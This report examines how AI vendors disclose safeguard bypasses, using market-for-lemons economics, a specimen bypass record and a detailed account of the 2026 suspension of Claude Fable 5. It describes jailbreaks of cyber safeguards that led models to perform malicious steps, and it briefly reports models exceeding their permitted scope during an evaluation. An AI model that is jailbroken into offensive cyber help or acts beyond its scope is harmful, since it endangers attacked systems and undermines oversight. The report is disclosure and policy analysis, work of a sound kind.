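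In its published servicing criteria for Windows, Microsoft distinguishes security boundaries, such as the one between ordinary programs and the core of the operating system, from weaker features that make attacks harder without reliably stopping them. Microsoft commits to fixing sufficiently severe flaws in the boundaries but generally makes no such promise for the weaker features.

OpenAI states its priorities in a similar way but makes no such promise. It says in the GPT-5.6 card that it concentrates on universal cyber bypasses and worries less about those that work for a single task. Serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker who needed a new bypass for each exchange would make slow progress. That reasoning is weaker when one answer is enough to do harm. A vendor that adopted Microsoft's distinction would have to say which safeguards it will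 repair, for which kinds of bypass, and which safeguards customers should treat only as obstacles to attackers.

### When the model misbehaves by itself

OpenAI's September 2026 framework for reporting misalignment incidents deals mainly with cases in which a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users, rather than with bypasses, which start with a person trying to defeat a safeguard.

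In August, OpenAI published an account of a routine cyber evaluation that AISI had begun in simulated networks on 25 July. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August that models had sometimes gone beyond the permitted scope. Of the 19 events AISI identified, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. Because the models were working on a task that testers had given them, the events provide little evidence of how well OpenAI's safeguards resist malicious users.

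The account shows that a vendor can publish dates, the number of events and the model involved without explaining how to repeat them. OpenAI could report bypasses in the same form. Some events will belong in both records, such as when someone uses a bypass to start an AI agent that then attacks systems the person never mentioned. Each record should therefore include whether anyone was trying to defeat a safeguard.

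### A specimen bypass record

A useful entry can be short. Suppose the developer of the bookseller's assistant publishes a record for the businesses that use it, and the spoiler bypass gets this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date reported | 1 March 2026, by an outside user |
| Safeguard | Spoiler classifier, version 4 |
| Severity | High, by the developer's own grading; one technique unlocked endings, solutions and scores |
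| Original success rate | 130 of 200 requests |
| Status | Partly fixed in version 5, released on 8 April |
| Remaining success rate | 6 of 300 requests, tested on 10 April by an outside company using variations the developer had not seen |
| Effect on harmless requests | Wrong refusals rose from 4 to 12 in 400 |
| Customer action | Switch off questions about new detective novels until the next retest on 1 June |

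The entry contains no request that anyone could copy. The bookseller can still learn from it that the fix removed most of the problem but caused eight more wrong refusals in every 400 harmless requests. The remaining success rate is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 4 per cent. If attempts were independent, a reader who tried 50 times would have about a 64 per cent chance of getting a spoiler. The developer therefore still recommends a precaution, despite the encouraging status.

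OpenAI's account of its automated search has enough detail to fill in much of this form, including the success rates before and after the fix. Its account of AISI's work on GPT-5.6 gives the finder, the kind of safeguard, a rough idea of the effort and a vague status. It does not give the dates of the fixes, the remaining success rate or advice to customers.

### How a true record can mislead

Even a completed form can be misleading. If the developer retested the spoiler fix only on novels, it could truthfully report no failures while the assistant still gave away crossword solutions. An entry therefore has to list the test requests and who chose them.

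Selective testing can also make a safeguard look worse than it is. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that its monitoring system caught 80.6 per cent of high-risk cyber cases and 94.8 per cent of high-risk biological cases in deliberately difficult tests. The system might catch a larger share of dangerous requests in ordinary use, but skilled attackers will also send difficult requests, so the harder tests may be more relevant.

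Published results also depend on which safeguards are active during testing. OpenAI runs some of its bypass tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that normally check its answers, so customers may face a lower risk than those results suggest. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests with the cyber safeguards disabled, and AISI warns that the results do not reflect performance with them on. Such tests indicate how much damage a complete bypass could do, but not how hard it would be to find one.

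Percentages and comparisons mean little if the vendor leaves out the totals behind them. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. The share blocked could have risen from 1 to 10 per cent, which would leave most of the activity untouched, or from 9 to 90 per cent. OpenAI also does not state the number of tasks beside the 0 per cent success rate after its fix, although the value of a clean retest depends on how many attempts failed.

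OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber bypass tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The missing total matters little here, because a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance even with only 100 requests per model. How OpenAI selected the requests matters more. If it chose techniques because they had worked on Sol, that choice would lower Sol's score, and part of Astra's advantage would disappear on a fresh set of requests.

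Reports of fixes also need dates, because a later change can undo a fix. In November 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi quoted OpenAI in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as saying it had adjusted both models' refusals "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Someone who had read months earlier that OpenAI had fixed a bypass could not assume the fix still worked in the new models. OpenAI dates some changes to its system cards, such as test results it added to the GPT-5.6 card on 3 August, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a change log.

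A change log for the document doesn't show whether old bypasses have started working again. OpenAI says it tests GPT-6 Astra against bypasses found in earlier testing periods, which is the right kind of check. If OpenAI published the date and result of the latest test beside each old bypass, customers could see which fixes still work in the model they use.

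## How customers read a record of bypasses

A business choosing between two AI assistants may find that one vendor lists twelve bypasses, with dates and retests, while the other lists none. The lists alone don't show whether the second vendor, whose record looks better, has excellent safeguards, has never tested them, or knows of bypasses and hasn't disclosed them. Economists have studied choices like this since 1970, mostly for goods that sellers know more about than buyers do.

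### When buyers cannot see quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, set out to explain why a nearly new car sells for so much less than a new one. Its owner has learned whether it is a good car or a bad one, called a lemon. Buyers can't tell, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. If that price is too low for the owners of good cars, they keep them, and most of the cars left on the market are lemons.

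The economist David Autor gives a numerical example of this in his MIT lecture notes, *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (2004). A good used car is worth $2,000 to a buyer and $1,600 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $1,000 to a buyer and $800 to its owner. If 40 per cent of the cars are lemons, buyers will pay $1,600 for a car of unknown quality, which is just enough for the owners of good cars to sell. If half are lemons, buyers will pay only $1,500, and the good cars disappear from the market, even though buyers would pay up to $2,000 for a car they knew was good.

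The market can even disappear. In Akerlof's example, the quality of cars varies evenly from worthless to excellent, and buyers value every car 50 per cent more than sellers do. At any price, sellers offer only the cars they value at less than that price. The average car on offer is therefore worth half the price to its seller and three quarters of the price to a buyer, so nobody buys.

AI safeguards have the same problem. If the bookseller can't distinguish a developer that spent heavily on testing from one that spent nothing, it will pay both the same, and the careful developer will make less profit. A driver soon notices a lemon, but the bookseller could use an assistant for years without learning how easily someone could bypass its safeguards.

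Akerlof's car owners know how good their cars are, but an AI developer that has never paid for serious testing may sincerely believe that its weak safeguards are strong. Customers therefore need to know how hard a developer looked for bypasses as well as what it found.

### Why silence can be bad news

Sellers of good products want to prove their quality, and this can force other sellers to reveal theirs. Autor gives the example of paintings worth between nothing and $100,000 to their owners, and 50% more to buyers. Owners can get a free, trustworthy appraisal. If only those with paintings worth at least $75,000 get one, buyers will pay an average of $56,250 for the rest. Owners of paintings worth more than that then want an appraisal too, which lowers the price of the remaining paintings to about $42,000. This continues until every owner has a reason to get an appraisal except the owner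 of a worthless painting.

Milgrom (1979) concluded in *Good News and Bad News* that buyers will assume "any product information withheld by a salesman is unfavorable to his product". Sanford Grossman reached a similar result for sellers who set their own prices. By the same logic, a developer with three minor bypasses should publish them so that customers don't mistake it for one with ten, and the one with ten should publish so that they don't mistake it for one with thirty. Eventually only the worst developers would stay silent, a process economists call unravelling.

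Most markets don't work this neatly, and why sellers fail to disclose voluntarily is a central question in Dranove and Jin's 2010 review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. For AI bypasses, much depends on whether customers know that there is something to disclose. If a vendor might have no information, customers can't tell whether its silence means bad news or no news.

That excuse is weak for the developers of leading models. The UK AI Security Institute repeatedly found universal bypasses in GPT-5.6, so customers have good reason to think that comparable models have them too. A leading developer that reports none has probably searched or published too little. A small company with an unusual assistant may never have received a report, but that may be because it provides no way to send one, as appeared to be the case for more than a third of the vendors in Piao, Li and Woods's sample.

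Disclosure also has to be cheap. When Autor makes the appraisal cost $5,000, it pays for itself only if the painting is worth at least $10,000 to its owner, because a sale creates a gain equal to half that value. An outside retest of a safeguard may cost a start-up nearly as much as it costs a large developer, so customers who treat every silent vendor as dishonest would penalise some that are merely small. A vendor that publishes bypasses also risks helping attackers, providing evidence for a lawsuit and frightening customers who misread the record.

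Customers must also be able to check the claims. A trustworthy appraisal separates good paintings from bad ones because the owner of a bad painting cannot get a good appraisal. A vendor that writes its own record can leave out its worst bypasses, so an outside tester's confirmation is more useful than further detail from the vendor. However, Akerlof noted that private institutions that help solve the problem of hidden quality, such as outside testers, can acquire harmful concentrations of power. If one testing company's approval became essential for selling AI, its mistakes and prices would affect the whole market.

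A record of bypasses influences customers only if they care about the failures it describes. A bookseller has a commercial reason to keep its assistant from revealing spoilers, but it may pay nothing extra for one that is better at refusing weapons advice, because strangers would suffer most of the harm. Even perfectly informed customers would then give vendors little reason to improve that safeguard.

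### A worked example of belief updating

Suppose half of 100 AI vendors have strong security processes, meaning that they test their safeguards thoroughly and fix the flaws they find. Of the strong vendors, 70 per cent publish their known bypasses, compared with 20 per cent of the weak ones. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a customer should reason.

| | Publish bypasses | Stay silent | Total |
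|---|---|---|---|
| Strong vendors | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Weak vendors | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Share that are strong | 78% | 27% | 50% |

Before looking for a record, the bookseller should give a vendor a 50 per cent chance of being strong. If the vendor publishes its bypasses, the chance rises to 78 per cent, because 35 of the 45 vendors that publish are strong. If it publishes none, the chance falls to 27 per cent, or 15 out of 55, so a silent vendor may still be strong.

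A bookseller that only counts entries reaches the opposite conclusion. It sees twelve bypasses from one vendor and none from another, and picks the vendor with none, which has a 27 per cent chance of being strong, compared with 78 per cent for the other. If most customers do this, strong vendors lose sales by publishing and have a reason to stop publishing.

Counting bypasses is also misleading when both vendors publish. Suppose one lists 12 bypasses after 1,200 hours of expert testing and the other lists 3 after 60 hours. The first vendor's testers needed an average of 100 hours per bypass, and the second vendor's needed 20. If the testers had similar skills and access and counted bypasses the same way, the product with the shorter list was easier to break.

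The bookseller should therefore also read the entries. Suppose the record shows several severe bypasses that have gone unfixed for months, and that 10 per cent of strong publishing vendors have such a record, compared with 50 per cent of weak ones. Among the 45 publishing vendors, an average of 3.5 strong and 5 weak ones would have such a record, so the chance that this vendor is strong falls from 78 to 41 per cent. On these numbers, a vendor with a bad record is still more likely to be strong than one that publishes nothing. This would no longer hold if bad records were rare enough among strong vendors or common enough among weak ones.

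Customers learn less from publication if weak vendors imitate it. If 60 per cent of weak vendors publish short, uncheckable lists, a vendor that publishes has only a 54 per cent chance of being strong, compared with 43 per cent for one that stays silent. Customers can widen this gap again by giving credit only for evidence that is hard to fake, such as a named outside tester or an old bypass that they can ask an expert to retest.

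Other evidence should affect how much silence matters. If good results in independent tests had already made the bookseller 80 per cent confident that a vendor was strong, silence would lower that confidence to 60 per cent. The bookseller might reasonably prefer that vendor to an unknown one with no record.

### How people respond to silence and bad news

**Many people are less sceptical of silence than the theory assumes.** *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they received repeated feedback.

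How much the senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. If the same is true of AI vendors, a vendor that doesn't disclose known bypasses may have judged correctly that its customers won't hold the silence against it.

In the worked example, a strong vendor gains more from publishing when customers interpret silence correctly. Publishing then raises the probability they assign to the vendor being strong from 27 to 78 per cent, a gain of 51 percentage points. If customers ignore silence, that probability stays at 50 per cent when the vendor doesn't publish, so the gain from publishing is only 28 points. A vendor might accept the drawbacks of publishing for the larger gain but not for the smaller one.

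AI customers probably get less feedback than participants in a repeated experiment. A business may choose an assistant once a year and never learn what the vendor it rejected had concealed. According to a VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure, policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". A public list of AI vendors that had declined to answer a standard question about bypasses would help, because customers could then tell a refusal from a lack of news.

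**Good sellers sometimes withhold their results too.** In 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona introduced hygiene grades from A to D and let restaurants choose whether to display them. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues examined inspections from 2007 to 2013 and found that only 58 per cent of inspections after the change resulted in a grade being posted online. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to disclose them, as the theory predicts. But among restaurants with an A, the better ones disclosed less often than the worse ones.

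Bederson and colleagues think the best explanation is a mixture of signalling and countersignalling. A restaurant that only just earned its A displays the card to distinguish itself from B restaurants, whereas an excellent restaurant may show its confidence by not displaying it. A famous AI developer could likewise withhold its record of bypasses, but its customers would have less reason to accept this as a sign of confidence. Diners can judge a restaurant partly by its reputation and their own visits, while few customers can see how well a safeguard resists skilled attackers.

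The restaurant data also cover what sellers did, not where people ate, so an AI vendor can't use them to judge whether a published grade would win it customers.

**Investors react only slightly to news of software flaws.** In *Do Security Vulnerability Announcements Impact Software Vendors*, Telang and Wattal collected reports of software vulnerabilities from leading national newspapers and industry sources. They used an event study, which compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price otherwise expected. On average, a vendor lost about 0.6 per cent of its market value when someone reported a vulnerability in its product.

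For a company worth $50 billion, a 0.6% fall in market value is $300 million, which may be enough to make executives nervous about publishing. But the 0.6% figure comes from flaws that newspapers and industry sources reported, so it may overstate the effect of a routine entry in a vendor's own record. It also reflects investors' guesses about future profits, which combine lost customers with repair costs, lawsuits and bad publicity, so nobody can use it to work out how many customers left.

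Microsoft's regular security updates are closer to a routine bypass record. According to TechCentral.ie's *Security disclosures tip the stock market* (2008), Anthony Bettini of the security company McAfee found that Microsoft's share price was routinely lower on the days it released them. The falls were fairly small and brief compared with other market movements, and Bettini attributed much of the effect to press coverage and concern about the disclosures. Microsoft was huge and its customers could not easily leave, so a young AI company might suffer more. Bettini also warned that a clever investor could manipulate the disclosure process for profit, which is another reason for vendors to publish on a fixed schedule.

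**No published study appears to measure how an AI vendor's sales, renewals or prices change after it publishes a record of bypasses.** The closest evidence on customer behaviour is the study of American server software, in which many organisations kept vulnerable versions when safer ones were available. Many business customers may also overlook a bypass record, whatever they say about security.

A survey can't fill this gap, because people can say that openness increases their trust without having to act on it. An experiment in which shoppers choose between products with different security labels is closer to a real decision, but it still measures stated preferences unless the participants spend their own money. A better test would use real contracts. A large reseller of AI services could show the bypass records to a random half of its business customers and compare what the two groups bought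 and renewed. The reseller would also need to track whether customers limited what the assistant could do, since a customer who reads the record and takes precautions has benefited from it even if she buys the same product.

### What a business can do with a record

Customers get more from a bypass record if they decide in advance what would change their minds. Suppose the bookseller's assistant can look up orders and issue refunds, and the developer reports a partly fixed bypass that makes the assistant ignore its refund rules. The bookseller can keep the assistant but remove its permission to issue refunds, or let it refund up to £20 and send larger claims to staff. If someone succeeds ten times before the bookseller notices, it could lose at most £200 with the £20 limit, compared with £5,000 with a £500 limit.

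The bookseller can also add its own check. In the specimen record for the spoiler bypass, the technique still succeeded in 2 per cent of attempts after the fix. A second filter that catches 80 per cent of the remaining spoilers would cut that rate to 0.4 per cent. Someone who tries 50 times would then have about an 18 per cent chance of getting at least one spoiler, down from about 64 per cent. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the second filter doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. A filter from the same developer may fail against the same technique, so the bookseller should test the two together, including on harmless requests.

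For a new purchase, the most useful step is to send every vendor the same questions. A vendor that might have stayed silent then has to answer, decline or lie, and the customer can compare the answers more easily than reports that each vendor designed for itself.

| Question for the vendor | A useful answer | A reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Which bypasses confirmed in the past year still work on the product we would buy? | Severity, affected features and precautions | A statement that the vendor takes safety seriously |
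| How much expert testing did this version receive? | Hours, the testers' access and who employed them | A low number of bypasses with no figure for effort |
| Who retested the fixes? | A named tester, dates and numbers of attempts | "Resolved", with no result |
| How did the fixes affect harmless requests? | Wrong refusals before and after | No measurement |
| May we test the assistant and report what we find? | Written permission and a safe way to report | Terms that forbid testing |

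The bookseller shouldn't ask for the working method. It rarely needs the method to choose a precaution, and giving it to every customer would amount to publishing it. A bank with its own security laboratory may need more detail to test its checks, but the vendor could share that detail separately under a confidentiality agreement.

Answers to a questionnaire describe the product on the day the vendor gives them. The contract has to cover what happens later. The bookseller could ask the developer to:

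- give notice within three working days of confirming a severe bypass of a safeguard that the bookseller uses, with its severity, its fix status and any recommended precautions;
- provide an interim measure within 14 days and report the results of a retest within 60;
- warn the bookseller before a change to a safeguard that is likely to increase wrong refusals;
- let the bookseller switch off the affected feature without paying for it, and leave the contract if the developer misses the deadline.

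These periods are examples. A company whose assistant can move money would want notice within hours, while one that uses its assistant to suggest crossword clues could wait for a monthly summary. Customers gain more from deadlines for notice and interim measures, which they can easily check, than from a promise to stop all bypasses, which would be worth little because no developer can reliably keep it.

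The contract should also cover a sudden loss of service, like the one Claude Fable 5's customers suffered. A business that depends on one model needs a tested alternative, or at least staff who can take over the work.

A small bookseller probably can't negotiate any of this with a large developer, but it can buy through a reseller that has negotiated better terms, or join other booksellers in asking for them. Akerlof thought merchants earned their profits partly by identifying good merchandise and guaranteeing its quality. An AI reseller could do the same by checking bypass records for customers who lack the expertise.

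Changing vendors is worthwhile if the record shows repeated slow fixes or the vendor won't answer the questions. But the customer should first compare the new vendor's evidence with the current vendor's. Otherwise, it may exchange known weaknesses that it can manage for unknown ones.

### The cost of publishing first and the cost of exposure

The first vendor to publish its known bypasses takes a risk that later ones don't, because customers have no other record to compare with its own and competitors can point to their empty lists. A vendor that keeps quiet avoids this risk but may be worse off later if somebody reveals what it knew.

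In the worked example, a sceptical customer thinks a silent vendor has a 27 per cent chance of being strong. Suppose one in ten silent strong vendors is hiding a severe bypass, compared with half of silent weak ones. If the customer learns that this vendor was hiding one, that estimate falls to 7 per cent. The estimate of a customer who had ignored the silence and stayed at 50 per cent would fall by more. Vendors therefore gain the most by concealing bypasses from trusting customers, but also lose the most trust if those customers find out.

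Whether concealment pays depends on the chance of exposure. A vendor with annual sales of $100 million might lose 4 per cent of them, or $4 million, by publishing a bypass first, and 20 per cent, or $20 million, if it concealed the bypass and was exposed. Concealment would then have the lower expected cost if the chance of exposure was below one in five. The vendor might judge that a single bypass has a 15 per cent chance of being exposed during the year, and decide to say nothing.

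The decision to conceal looks worse as concealed bypasses accumulate. If a vendor conceals ten, each with an independent 15 per cent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one comes out is about 80 per cent. The tenth entry in a published record probably harms the vendor much less than the first, because customers have already learned what such a record is.

Customers can also lower the cost of being the first vendor to publish. If large buyers ask all vendors the same questions, or several vendors publish on the same day in the same format, no single vendor looks unusually unsafe. If that reduced the cost of publishing from $4 million to $1 million, publishing would be cheaper than concealing whenever the chance of exposure was above 5 per cent, and the vendor with a single bypass should then publish it.

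All these sums are invented, because no one has measured how many sales an AI vendor loses by publishing first or by being caught concealing a bypass. They also count only the vendor's own losses. Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money that cheated buyers lose and the honest business that dishonesty drives away. Customers who discover that one AI vendor hid a severe bypass may stop believing other vendors' records, even accurate ones. The vendor that hid the bypass doesn't bear the other vendors' losses, so it will conceal more than is good for the market even if it calculates its own risks correctly.

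## How one reported bypass took Claude Fable 5 offline

After Amazon told the US government about a bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards, every customer lost access to the model for more than two weeks, even though Anthropic had been fairly open about the safeguards' limits.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, went to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of important software. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that hand any request they flag to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that it probably couldn't completely prevent universal bypasses, but aimed to make them slow and costly enough that they could be stopped before anyone used them widely. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites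 a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and officials had not objected.

### From Amazon's test to the government's order

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and a Glasswing partner. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the week of the release, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. This was ordinary coordinated disclosure until Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that the cyber abilities of other companies' leading models worried him too. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials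 that evening or the next morning.

It is unclear why Amazon was testing the model. Fortune (2026) reports that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on it. If so, Jassy was answering a request, not circumventing Anthropic. An Amazon spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied this, saying only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that "we don't share the details of these discussions".

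On Friday 12 June, at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Herrera and Nolan describe its terms from a copy that Bloomberg News obtained. Anthropic needed government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign staff. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off by about 10 p.m.

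Fable 5 had been public for just over three days. Most customers learned from Anthropic's announcement that evening both that someone had reported a bypass and that they could no longer use the model.

### Two accounts of 12 June

Much of the public record of that Friday comes from unnamed sources on both sides, who disagree on nearly every important point.

| Point in dispute | Anthropic and people close to it | The administration and people close to it |
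|---|---|---|
| Warning | A call at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat | Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily |
| What the bypass unlocked | A few minor software flaws that other public models can also find | Dangerous cyber capabilities |
| The right response | A narrow bypass does not justify recalling a product | Anthropic should have fixed the bypass or paused access |

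Both versions of the warning may be partly true. According to Digital Today, a Korean news site retelling Politico's report, officials waited about 75 minutes for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to take their call, and three more calls followed. Another official, quoted by the privacy association IAPP, called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Officials may have regarded these conversations as ample warning, while Anthropic felt it had been told to act without being told why.

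*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives an account closer to the administration's. It states that the order came when Anthropic did not immediately fix the bypass and disable access. Anthropic could hardly have fixed the bypass in 90 minutes, because it later needed a newly trained classifier to block the technique. But it could have switched the model off while it investigated, and it chose not to. Anthropic and the administration therefore disagreed mainly about whether the bypass was serious enough to justify a pause.

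Anthropic's description of the bypass changed slightly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on 12 June, said that the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed identified a small number of minor, previously known flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, at least eight in all, could write the same exploit code.

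Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, who largely agreed with Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers had used software with publicly known flaws and new code with deliberately planted ones. She saw the results as routine defensive work. Anthropic chose her as a reader, but she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and said Anthropic was not paying her (Atlantic article, quoted in Willison, 2026).

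All this is good evidence that weaker models could do the tasks in Amazon's report. It doesn't rule out that the same technique could have unlocked harder tasks, and an official worried about Mythos-level hacking would want to know whether it could. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but the public has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion.

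The administration's evidence is weaker. We Got This Covered, an entertainment site repeating Politico's reporting, cites a senior White House official who said the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified Amazon's findings. The official may have meant only that the bypass worked, which Anthropic later confirmed.

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the order stemmed partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Fortune describes the same Semafor report differently, writing that officials suspected the group had used the bypass that Amazon found. Access through a stolen or misused Mythos account would be a failure of access control, but if the group used the bypass, the bypass is far more dangerous than Anthropic's tests suggest.

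Relations between Anthropic and the government were bad before Amazon called. The government had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the approved list for Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. According to the same report, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. The bypass probably prompted the order without being its only cause.

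### Whether testers had found a universal bypass

Anthropic wrote in its 12 June statement that no tester had yet found a universal bypass of Fable 5. AISI's results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) make that claim look less reassuring.

Within a few hours, AISI's testers developed a bypass that got Fable 5 to answer single offensive cyber questions in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws. In about two more days, they extended it to tasks in which the model acts over many steps, and the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps. They could not reliably get it to complete long tasks, but were still trying when Anthropic released it. AISI called the results interim and warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long the bypass took to develop.

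Anthropic's card defines a universal bypass as one that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously". Anthropic's claim is defensible under that definition, because AISI's bypass was unreliable on long tasks. Under a looser definition, where one technique only has to work on a wide range of blocked requests, AISI arguably already had a universal bypass for single questions. Anthropic mentioned in its launch post that AISI had "made progress towards one", but left this out of its 12 June statement, when customers and officials had most reason to want the information.

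Anthropic also said in that statement that nobody had shown it a concerning narrow bypass that led to a harmful result. That is hard to reconcile with the malicious steps in AISI's test, unless Anthropic was counting only harm outside testing.

Other testers had less success. A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours of work and produced two bypasses, each limited to a single task. But its participants attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, could not automate their attacks through the API and could not rewind a conversation after a block. A private competition on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. The security company Trajectory Labs did get the modified Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, after five days of adapting its technique to the launch safeguards.

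Two days before Jassy's call, anyone who had read the card therefore knew that skilled testers could get past some of Fable 5's safeguards within hours. Amazon, a company that officials trusted, added a specific example in its report.

### How access returned

Negotiations began the day after the order. Quartz (2026) reports that Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross represented the government, while co-founder Tom Brown and policy chief Sarah Heck represented Anthropic. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote on X that the problem should be easy to resolve and "the ball is in Anthropic's court". By Tuesday the talks had ended without a deal. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can provide.

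On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5, the version without cyber safeguards, came back before Fable 5 because Anthropic could limit it to users the government trusted. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

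### What customers lost and what changed for them

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could switch to Opus 4.8. Switching was harder for businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for tools that called the model indirectly, check whether foreign employees could reach it, and review their promises to their own customers before moving work to another model. This legal advice covered possible problems, and no business appears to have published a detailed account of its losses from the suspension.

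Judging by Anthropic's announcements, subscribers suffered a small loss. The company had planned to include Fable 5 in its subscription plans at no extra cost from 9 to 22 June, but the order came on 12 June. When the model returned, subscribers got another week of access, until 7 July, capped at half of their weekly usage limit.

Anthropic's rule of keeping customers' data for 30 days predates the suspension. The company set it at launch for all use of its Mythos-class models, including through other companies' platforms, so that it could investigate new bypasses and attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. Customers with strict confidentiality duties may still have found the rule a greater obstacle than the weeks-long suspension.

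The classifier did change. Anthropic says the new one blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, and that the remaining cases may yield information too vague to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the 99 per cent figure is based on, or how many more harmless requests are flagged. At launch, the safeguards had intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

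Anthropic found a way to block the technique, although Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. Blocking it did weaken the model for defenders, as she had also predicted, and she later published a post titled "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

The benefit is less clear, because when the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right about the bypass, its customers now face more mistaken blocks while attackers can still get the same help from Opus 4.8. The fix improves security only if the technique could have unlocked something that Opus 4.8 cannot do.

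### What Anthropic promised the government

In return for the lifting of controls, Lutnick said, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, contribute to standards for later models and tell officials about malicious activity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports. Anthropic's own list goes further:

- It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them.
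- When it identifies a significant bypass or pattern of misuse, it will quickly investigate, notify the appropriate officials and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will show the government its reports on malicious users before publishing them, and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse set up under an executive order of 2 June.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

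The second promise would have applied most directly to Amazon's finding. But Anthropic sets no deadline for notifying officials and doesn't define "significant", and in June it would probably have judged the bypass too minor to qualify. None of the promises requires Anthropic to tell customers about a bypass, so a business that depends on Fable 5 could again learn of one only when the model is taken offline.

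### What might have prevented the shutdown

Any answer is a matter of judgement, since the government's full reasons are not public.

More disclosure before launch would probably not have been enough. Anthropic had already said that bypasses were inevitable and had published AISI's results, but a general warning doesn't help an official decide whether a particular bypass is dangerous. Anthropic's list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block would have been more useful, because officials could have checked Amazon's examples against it. Anthropic published that list only when it restored access.

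Telling the government sooner might have helped more. According to published accounts, officials first heard of the bypass from Amazon. If Anthropic had itself forwarded the report, with the results from weaker models, it would have looked less dismissive, and officials would have had its main argument in writing before they became alarmed. However, that argument failed when Anthropic made it by phone on 12 June. Officials had little reason to accept a company's assurance about its own product and no time to check it.

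With an agreed severity scale, such as the one Anthropic began drafting afterwards with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, both sides would have answered the same questions, but they could still have disagreed. Anthropic would have scored the bypass low because weaker models could do the same, while officials who feared Mythos-level attacks might have scored it high. A scale settles such a dispute only if both sides trust the scorer.

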